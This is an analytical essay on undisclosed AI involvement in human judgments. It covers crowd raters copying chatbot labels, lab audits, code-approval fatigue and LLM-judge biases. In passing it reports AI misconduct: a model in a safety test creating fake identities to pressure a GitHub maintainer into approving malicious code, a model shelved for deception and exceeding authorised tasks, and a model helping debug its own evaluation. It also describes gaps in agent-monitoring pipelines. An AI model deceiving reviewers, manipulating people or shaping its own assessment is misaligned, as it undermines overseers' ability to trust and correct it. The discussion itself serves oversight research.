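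The 2.4% false-alarm rate comes from the rival study's in-person participants. In Prolific's own test, its detector wrongly flagged none of 124 human surveys. But a detector with a 2.4% false-alarm rate would also flag none of 124 about one time in twenty, so Prolific's result can't rule that rate out.

With 1% flagged, the same assumptions give an impossible share of agents, about −1.4%. False alarms alone could account for every flag, so the data are consistent with no agents at all. They also suggest that the false-alarm rate on these platforms was below 2.4%, since at that rate the detector would have flagged more than 1% of people.

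Sensitivity matters more if the concern is that the true rate is higher than the flagged rate. Prolific's detector flagged all 125 surveys that AI completed in the test, but these came from only five agents, which each took the survey 25 times. It may do worse against agents designed to evade it.

| Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 100% | 97.6% | 13.9% |
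| 16% | 50% | 97.6% | 28.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 97.6% | Consistent with zero |
| 1% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Prolific's estimate therefore stays low unless its detector misses the great majority of agents. Westwood's complaint about access matters because an outside team with its own agents could find out fairly quickly whether the detector misses that many.

The correction can also raise an estimate. In the 2023 follow-up it moved the figure from 33.3% to 35.4%, because the classifier was expected to mislabel more AI-written summaries than human-written ones. Xu and Malkin's 8% can't be corrected this way, because they did not know their method's error rates. If it wrongly flagged no one but detected only half the people who used AI, the true rate on Prolific would have been 16%.

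All of this concerns rates in a group. It is harder to tell whether a vendor can trust a single flag enough to dismiss someone, and the answer depends on the rate in the group as well as on the detector.

### From written answers to preference labels

The known rates belong to particular tasks and platforms:

| Task | Where and when | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical summary, no rule on AI | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries that a classifier called AI-written | 33–46% |
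| Medical summary, no rule on AI | Prolific, July 2023 | The same | 28–35% |
| Medical summary, direct request and a hurdle | Prolific, July 2023 | The same | About 16% |
| Survey with open questions | Prolific, 2025 | People whose typing or pasting suggested outsourced text | 8–9% |
| Survey with open questions | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | People who pasted suspiciously or admitted AI use | 84% |
| Whole survey | Platforms other than Mechanical Turk, 2026 | Responses that Prolific's detector attributed to agents or bots | 1% or less |
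| Preference labels for commercial models | OpenAI projects and Outlier, 2026 | Contractors' accounts | Unknown |

A number from another row would not be a reliable estimate for the last row, because preference labelling gives people different reasons to use AI. A rater can often choose between two short answers faster than they could paste both into a chatbot, but comparing two long answers about contract law might take half an hour, and a chatbot would save a lot of that work. Contractors risk dismissal for using AI, whereas the people who summarised abstracts in 2023 had no rule against it. Contractors probably also use chatbots more than most people do, and in the 2023 follow-up, frequent users were about 19 percentage points more likely to use one for the task.

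Many projects, such as OpenAI's Project Lily, ask for a written critique as well as a choice. A contractor might make the choice unaided and let a chatbot write the critique. Something like this may have happened in the drone survey, which included a multiple-choice question to check that people had understood a paragraph. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried them, but only 67% of the people flagged for AI use did, compared with 91% of the others. Those who got it wrong presumably picked an answer themselves, without much care. Most of the flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, so the carelessness may have more to do with the platform than with AI. Still, a vendor that finds AI-written critiques can't conclude that AI also produced the preference labels beside them.

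The share of workers who copy can also differ from the share of labels they copy. If 5 of 100 contractors copy every choice and each submits four times as many labels as an honest colleague, they supply 20 labels for every 95 honest ones, or about 17% of the dataset. But copying doesn't always make people faster. In the drone survey, people flagged for AI use took a median of ten minutes and the others took six, although this difference could have been due to chance.

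The gap between the platforms would matter a great deal to a developer testing an LLM judge. The judge in the earlier example agrees with real people 70% of the time. Its measured agreement would be about 72% if raters had copied 9% of the labels, and 91% if they had copied 84%.

Vendors are best placed to replace these guesses with a measurement. They could ask a random sample of raters to record their screens, with notice and extra pay, and compare the labels with those from unrecorded work. Raters would behave better while recording, so a difference between the two sets would be informative. More simply, Mercor could publish how many contractors it has removed for AI use and how many it employed over the same period, which would give at least a lower bound on the rate.

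## How common it is in red teaming, audits and deployment approvals

No one has published a count of how often the red-teamer, auditor or approver credited with a judgment took it from an AI system or another person. Researchers who studied data labelling could recruit workers on a public platform and examine their submissions. They can't study release reviews this way, because the reviews happen inside a handful of companies that keep the records.

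AI companies disclose a fair amount about where they openly use AI, and outside auditors have begun to describe what they saw. There are also counts of quick or automated approvals in coding, scientific peer review and health insurance. None of this shows how often release decisions are credited to people who didn't make them, but it gives some idea of where people are likely to be exercising little judgment.

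### Where models grade the tests

A company that releases a model usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and the tests it went through. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes automated audits in which one model sets up situations that might bring out bad behaviour and another scores the resulting conversations, so readers can tell that the scores came from an AI.

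The same card also discloses that staff, working under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence its own assessment. A researcher who signed off on those results might have reviewed them carefully and still relied on numbers the model had helped to produce, a possibility few readers of a results table would think to ask about.

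In Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, people read only a small fraction of the flagged transcripts. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic released in September, one monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to people. At five minutes each, reading all the flagged transcripts would take more than 8,000 hours a week, the work of about 200 full-time staff.

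Some filtering is therefore unavoidable. But a manager might later report that people had reviewed the most worrying transcripts, when software had decided which ones those were. Probably no one would read the transcript of a serious incident that the system ranked 5,000th. Anthropic has published the figures, so this is disclosed assistance. It would become undisclosed if a safety case based on the same monitoring mentioned only the human review.

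Companies also name the people who decide whether to deploy a model. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, leadership decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Such documents establish who answers for a release, but they generally don't record how long those people spent on the evidence, or whether they read the test results themselves or only a model's summary.

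### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public a way to track the share of AI research that AI performs. Its main estimate, based on ratings by Claude, is that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader rated the tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. Claude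 did not reach full autonomy on any of the work measured, but AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of it.

Because Anthropic disclosed that Claude did the rating, a reader can ask how much an error by the grader would matter. Suppose that it wrongly moved one in ten collaborative tasks up to the "led" level and made no other mistakes. If exactly 90% of the work was really either collaborative or led by AI, the true share led by AI, x, would satisfy:

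x + 0.1 × (90% − x) = 26%

That gives x ≈ 19%, which is still a large share but a noticeably smaller one.

The February figure was below 1%, which suggests that the grader rarely made this mistake then. A grader that often made it would have reported several per cent even if Claude had led nothing, provided that collaboration was already common in February and that Anthropic used the same method for both months. The grader could have become more generous since, as the tasks changed. Anthropic could check by asking staff to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like this one.

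The 26% covers research and development as a whole, so it isn't an estimate of how many reviews or approvals Claude decided. A company might let Claude run a quarter of its experiments but leave every release decision to people, or it might do the reverse.

### What an outside auditor saw

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has described one of its audits in unusual detail. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data also included forecasts of a future model's performance, according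 to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks, which METR estimated was growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Choosing a headline figure from that range took judgment, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the conclusion to "most" of the METR staff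 who worked on it. Crediting most of a team is more informative than crediting an organisation, because readers learn that somebody disagreed or held back.

Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR accepts that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

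METR's name on this audit matters a great deal because most of the best evidence is unpublished, so a sceptic has to trust that METR's staff looked at it and thought about it. If METR had published all the evidence, the sceptic could repeat the analysis and would hardly care who had done it first.

METR gives reasons both to trust its work and to be cautious about it. It took no payment from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR warns that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. It also reports that, midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

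The auditors at METR also used AI, with free tokens from Anthropic (the units in which AI companies measure and sell the use of their models). They used most of the tokens to analyse data. If the tokens were for Claude, as seems likely, Claude helped to analyse evidence about its own developer. METR disclosed its use of the tokens, but readers would learn more from a list of the calculations that a person had repeated.

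Kwa, a METR researcher, included a similar disclosure in an online post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. In a note at the top, Kwa writes that the mathematics "was checked by Claude but not a second human", that the conclusions are Kwa's own, and that others at METR disagree. Very few sign-offs disclose this much about who formed a judgment, who or what checked it, and who does not endorse it.

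### When the auditor and the company disagree

Outsiders can't easily tell whether an auditor who agrees with everything has judged carefully or not judged at all. Disagreement reveals more. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

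METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing (November 2026) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

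In an earlier review, METR (2026) went further and found the evidence in the same part of Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions. It also noticed that the summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

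METR found one miscounted answer in a survey, so it must have looked at the responses and not just at Anthropic's summary of them. This is about as good a sign as an outsider could hope for that METR formed its own judgment rather than reviewing in name only. METR also discloses in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not consider whether Anthropic had been right to keep the underlying evidence out of the report.

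METR has conducted other reviews similarly. To review a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Reading the internal review was sensible, but it showed METR the company's verdict, possibly before METR had reached its own. In its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let the companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but gave them no editorial control.

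In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified the fixes.

All of this is decent evidence that METR's staff form the judgments that METR publishes. It isn't good evidence about auditors in general, because METR chose to publish its methods and conflicts of interest, and an auditor with something to hide would not publish theirs.

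### Outside auditors by the end of December

There will soon be many more audits to judge. In September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire theirs by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist.

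Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access much like an employee's, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to be experts in how tests of frontier models go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

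The deadline requires companies to hire an auditor, but it doesn't determine how much the auditor examines. Skilled auditors are likely to be scarce. METR's November assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and covered one broad question at one company. Doing the same at all six companies would take about 165 person-weeks, or more than three years of one person's work, and a full audit covers many more questions. An auditor with a tight contract will be strongly tempted to let a model read the documents and draft the findings, and a company will be tempted to accept a report with a respected name on it.

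An auditor with a well-tested AI assistant may find more problems than one without. But the number of signed audits will rise in 2027, and unless auditors' contracts require them to record who or what examined each piece of evidence, as financial auditors must, no one will know whether the amount of human judgment has risen too.

### Reviews that have stopped a model

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI describes three stages for a new model. The company first keeps the model in a sealed research environment, then lets staff use it under close monitoring, and finally releases it to the public with protections against misuse. OpenAI requires a review before each move to the next stage.

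Some decisions involve no human reviewer. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy, explains that training runs have no internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. After an order to halt, the system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. Few people would want these stops to wait for a committee, but the reviews between stages require someone to weigh conflicting evidence.

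These reviews can block a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

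The board's committee has also used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk v. Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job.

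A reviewer who approves everything without reading would never refuse a model, so these cases show that OpenAI's process is not always a formality. They are weaker evidence of how often it is one, because nobody outside the company knows how many models the committee reviewed, and two delays in five reviews would mean something different from two in fifty. A refusal also doesn't show who formed the judgment, since managers who always followed an LLM judge's scores could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just as promptly. The episode does show that a bad result can reach someone with the power to act on it, and that the person will sometimes act despite a considerable commercial cost.

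A company can also avoid refusing a release by changing its standard. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that companies should honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release something will find reasons why it doesn't. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may relax a rule on good evidence, but wants the bar to be much higher when a release is pending. A signer may read all the evidence and still be approving a model under a rule rewritten the week before.

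### Approving an agent's actions and code

Far more data exist on the small approvals that software developers give all day. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic worried that people who see so many prompts stop paying attention to them.

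The approval rate alone can't show whether users have judged the requests they approved. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 60 that were only unhelpful, approving 93%. A user who clicked without reading and refused 7% at random would also approve 93%, but would let through more than nine of the ten dangerous requests on average. Only planted errors would distinguish the two users, as with the bankers who followed credit scores.

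Anthropic responded by letting a model decide instead. In auto mode, a classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. That is a high miss rate for a security control, but a user who has stopped reading would miss nearly all of them. The change also makes the record more accurate, because actions the classifier let through no longer appear as approved by a person.

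Experienced users were already more likely to let the agent act without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code do this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be better supervision even though it produces fewer recorded approvals.

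Code review is closer to a sign-off, because a colleague has to approve a change before it becomes part of the product. When Anthropic launched an AI code reviewer in March 2026, it disclosed that 16% of its own pull requests had received substantive comments before it used the tool, compared with 54% afterwards. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect, so people had probably been approving many changes with real faults in them. Reviewers who left no substantive comments may still have read the changes closely and found nothing worth mentioning. A person at Anthropic still gives the final approval, but now sees the AI's comments first.

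Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. Of those surveyed, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits from worry about unchecked code, but people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness in a survey, so the share who always check may well be lower.

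An approver can also base a judgment on false evidence. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer of a project on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, which reports Anthropic's account of the incident, the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. A maintainer who gave in would have read the code and made a decision, but partly on the basis of opinions from several people who did not exist.

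These figures concern approvals that take seconds or minutes, while a decision to release a model takes much longer. They are still relevant because a release review depends on test software, monitoring and safeguards, which are all code, and somebody approved each change to that code.

### Peer reviewers and insurance doctors

Researchers have measured similar behaviour in two groups outside the AI companies. One is peer reviewers at machine-learning conferences, who resemble auditors in that they are experts who read technical work and give a verdict under names known to the organisers. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) studied the reviews that four conferences received after ChatGPT appeared. They compared how often certain words occurred in the reviews with how often people and ChatGPT used them, then estimated the mixture of human and ChatGPT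 text that best explained those frequencies, without trying to identify individual offenders.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences, depending on the conference. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to reply to authors afterwards. Reviews for Nature-family journals showed no comparable change.

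By late 2025, the detection company Pangram Labs had examined all of the roughly 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It classed 21% as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, as Naddaf (2025) reported in *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. These results can't be combined with those of Liang and colleagues to show a trend, because Liang and colleagues estimated a share of text, while Pangram counted whole reviews with a different detector. Pangram also sells AI detection, so it benefits from alarming results.

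As with the crowd workers' summaries, detecting chatbot text doesn't show whether a reviewer formed the judgment and used a chatbot only to write it up. The 21% is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how many reviews came entirely from a chatbot, including the judgment. It could be too low if some reviewers disguised chatbot text or adopted a chatbot's verdict and wrote it up themselves.

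Expertise offers little protection at AI companies either. The ICLR reviewers understood language models better than almost anyone and had professional reputations to protect, yet many used them anyway, apparently more when time was short. Safety teams under pressure to meet a launch date have the same reason to do so. But conference reviewers are unpaid, often have several papers to read, and seldom suffer for a careless review. A paid auditor who spends weeks on one company and publishes under a known name has much more to lose, so the ICLR rate probably overstates the problem among such auditors. It may be more accurate for junior testers who write dozens of severity ratings a day.

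*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes the insurance case, using internal records from Cigna, a large American health insurer. Cigna's software, which involved no language model, compared each claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for a given diagnosis. When they did not match, it sent the claim to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

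Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna responded that the system was a simple way to speed up payments for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because it handled bills for treatment patients had already received. Neither point is evidence that the doctors had examined the claims.

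Qualified doctors nominally reviewed claims on a very large scale, and their signatures implied medical judgment. The software may have been right about most of the claims, but the doctors were there to notice exceptions, which they couldn't do in 1.2 seconds.

An AI company's leaders approve only a few models a year, with the press and regulators watching, so 1.2-second approvals are unlikely at that level. The Cigna case is much more like the work lower down, where people confirm thousands of severity ratings, flagged outputs or code changes that software has already sorted. The incentives there are also similar, because quick approvals keep a launch on schedule, much as quick rejections saved Cigna money.

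The reporters could establish this because Cigna's system recorded how many claims each doctor handled and how long they took. AI companies presumably have similar logs for their review tools. If they published the median time reviewers spent on each flagged transcript, and how often reviewers overturned the AI's rating, outsiders would have their first real figures on sign-offs. A median of two seconds would be hard to reconcile with reviewers having read the transcripts, though a short median would not prove that their judgments were wrong, since some transcripts are obviously harmless.

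## Biases when AI judgments are recorded as human

Copying a chatbot's choices changes a preference dataset only where the chatbot picks a different answer than the credited rater would have. Chatbots often agree with people, but where they don't, a reward model can learn the chatbot's repeated errors as if they were human preferences. Researchers usually study these errors by giving an LLM judge two answers, changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Contractors who secretly ask a chatbot to choose presumably get similar verdicts, though they may use different models and prompts.

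### Length and polish

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta 375 pairs of answers, most of which differed in only one respect. In some pairs, the answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge would have called these pairs ties. Soumik scored each judge by subtracting the share of these pairs in which it chose plain prose from the share in which it chose markdown, so 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.10, and the other four scored between 0.40 and 0.76.

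To check whether people also prefer headings and bullet points, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, but the other four judges chose it in 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough because it comes from so few people and pairs, but the gap between it and the figures for the most biased judges is too large to dismiss.

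In other pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer answer (0.44 and 0.40 on the same kind of scale), GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. When Soumik cut an answer short, all five judges usually chose the complete one, so none of them simply favoured shorter answers.

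Those models are no longer current, and newer ones seem to undervalue length instead. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve bias tests on five LLM judges from 2026 and two older ones. They took 500 pairs of answers, one clearer than the other, and padded one answer in each pair. Padding the worse answer lowered the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo from 86% to 72% but had almost no effect on the 2026 judges. Padding the better answer lowered the typical 2026 judge's accuracy from 97% to 85%. Labels that contractors copied from chatbots in 2023 may therefore be biased toward longer answers, while labels they copy now may be biased against them. A developer who doesn't know which chatbot the contractors used can't tell which way to correct.

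### Confident and emotional tone

Language models also favor confident answers. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored confident and hedged answers from job interviews. The confident answers averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, and every model scored the hedged answers lower. Three debiasing methods narrowed the gap overall, but some models remained biased or became more biased.

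People often prefer confident speakers too, so these scores don't show how much copied labels would differ from real ones. But if a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and the right answer is "probably, but check with a pharmacist", a judge that marks down hedging could still teach the model to leave out the warning.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested emotional tone by having GPT-4 Turbo rewrite answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In another test, they added an invented citation. The table gives the typical 2026 judge's accuracy, which is how often it picked the answer that the researchers' data treated as better.

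| Change | No change | Worse answer changed | Better answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Invented citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |

Bias may not explain all of the fall to 30%. The rewriting could have made the answers less clear, and most people would probably also mark down an explanation of fractions in a fearful voice. The researchers point out that only human verdicts on the same answers could settle this. Distrusting an invented citation may also be sensible. But the judges' accuracy rose to 89% when the citation was on the worse answer, although they were no better at assessing the answers themselves, so a developer who saw only that figure would overestimate the judges.

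Some biases have weakened. Swapping the order of two answers used to change many verdicts, including about a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but it changed at most 6% of the 2026 judges' verdicts beyond what chance would produce.

### A model's own outputs and those of its relatives

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers it wrote. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found a tendency of this kind. Soumik's results were less consistent, and judges did not reliably favour answers from their own company's models. Self-preference would matter most if a contractor asked ChatGPT to compare a ChatGPT answer with one from a rival model or a person, and less if ChatGPT had written both answers.

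A related bias can occur when the judge has written neither answer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on two sets of questions, one of 500 and one of 805. If judges were neutral, GPT-4o and Gemini would give GPT-4o's student about the same rating.

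The researchers measured by what percentage the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the win rates both judges gave that student. If GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, GPT-4o's score would be 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than the average of 50%. They then averaged the two judges' scores. With students based on the small model Mistral-7B, this average was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Results with a second student model were similar. Preference leakage is therefore common but doesn't affect every pair of models.

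The judges were little better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. But when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges apparently respond to a familiar style without identifying its source.

Most of these students learned from text that the large models had written, whereas a contractor who copies a preference label passes on only a choice. The researchers also tested this case by training students on the large models' choices between pairs of existing answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini was then only 5.2%. If the average win rate were 50%, the related judge would give a win rate of 52.6% and the other 47.4%.

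Copied labels thus seem to transfer much less of a model's preferences than copied text does. But a five-point difference could still determine which of two versions a developer releases. If contractors copied labels from a GPT model and the developer later used a GPT model to judge the result, some of the apparent improvement might only reflect preferences that the judge shares with the model that supplied the labels.

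### Less variety than people show

Developers sometimes want to know how much people disagree. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used a dataset in which about 100 people had answered each question. In two of the dataset's three tasks, people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a given question, 60% might say it followed, 30% that it contradicted the other sentence and 10% that it did neither. The researchers gave the same questions to 32 language models and measured how closely the models' answers matched the proportions of people who chose each option.

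A few people chosen at random would also give a rough estimate of the proportions, and more people would give a better one. The 32 models did about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. The researchers calculated that even an unlimited number of models of the same kind would do only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 people, so adding more would hardly help.

This measure counts any departure from the human proportions, so the models' errors could come from favoring the wrong answers as well as from too little variety. Either would mislead a developer. Suppose 40% of people find a joke offensive. About four of ten real raters would probably object to it. If all ten ask the same chatbot, probably either all or none of them will object, and the developer will think the public agrees about the joke.

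### From copied labels to a trained model

Suppose a developer asks contractors to compare a short answer, A, with a long one, B. People prefer A 60% of the time. The contractors secretly copy a quarter of the labels from an LLM judge that prefers A only 20% of the time. The dataset then records this preference for A:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two reward scores depends on p, the recorded preference for A:

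r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Accurately credited labels would give a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, but the contaminated labels give ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. The reward model learns that people have no preference between the two answers, even though three-quarters of the labels came from people who prefer the short one.

The last stage of training can magnify the error. Suppose the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and training finds the best balance between earning reward and staying close to that model. The odds of a short answer then become e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table uses β = 0.2.

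| Labels copied | Recorded preference for A | Reward gap | Short answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| 10% | 56% | 0.24 | 77% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

When a tenth of the labels are copied, the recorded preference falls by only four points, but the share of short answers falls by eleven. Real training is messier and usually stops before it reaches the best balance, so the last column is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

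Close preferences are the easiest to overturn. If people preferred A 52% of the time instead of 60%, their preference would disappear from the data once contractors had copied about 6% of the labels from the same judge. If people preferred A 90% of the time, contractors would have to copy 57% of the labels. Copying by some raters is therefore unlikely to lead a developer to train a rude model, but it could easily lead them to misjudge how long the model's responses should usually be or how cautious it should be.

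The judge in the example favors longer answers, as many older judges did. A judge that penalized length more than people do would push the model towards answers that are too short. If the judge chose A 60% of the time, as people do, copying its choices would leave the recorded preference unchanged.

### Five names but fewer than two raters

The independent evidence that a developer loses when raters share errors can be calculated. Suppose that each rater's error has the same variance, and that ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the average of n raters is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times the variance for one rater. Independent raters would achieve the same variance with this number of people:

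effective raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For five raters whose errors correlate at 0.5, this gives 5 / 3, or about 1.7. Adding more raters at the same correlation cannot raise the number above 2.

When two of three raters ask the same chatbot, the three labels reflect only two views. Averaging the labels counts the chatbot's view twice, so if the two views are equally reliable, the three labels are worth only 1.8 independent ones.

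Using different chatbots doesn't remove the problem, as the earlier panels of LLM judges showed. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, when an emotional rewrite changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first verdict stayed the same. Three studies have measured the correlation between judges' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used LLM judges to check labels for online products, counted each combination of model and prompt as a judge.

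| Judges | Number | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

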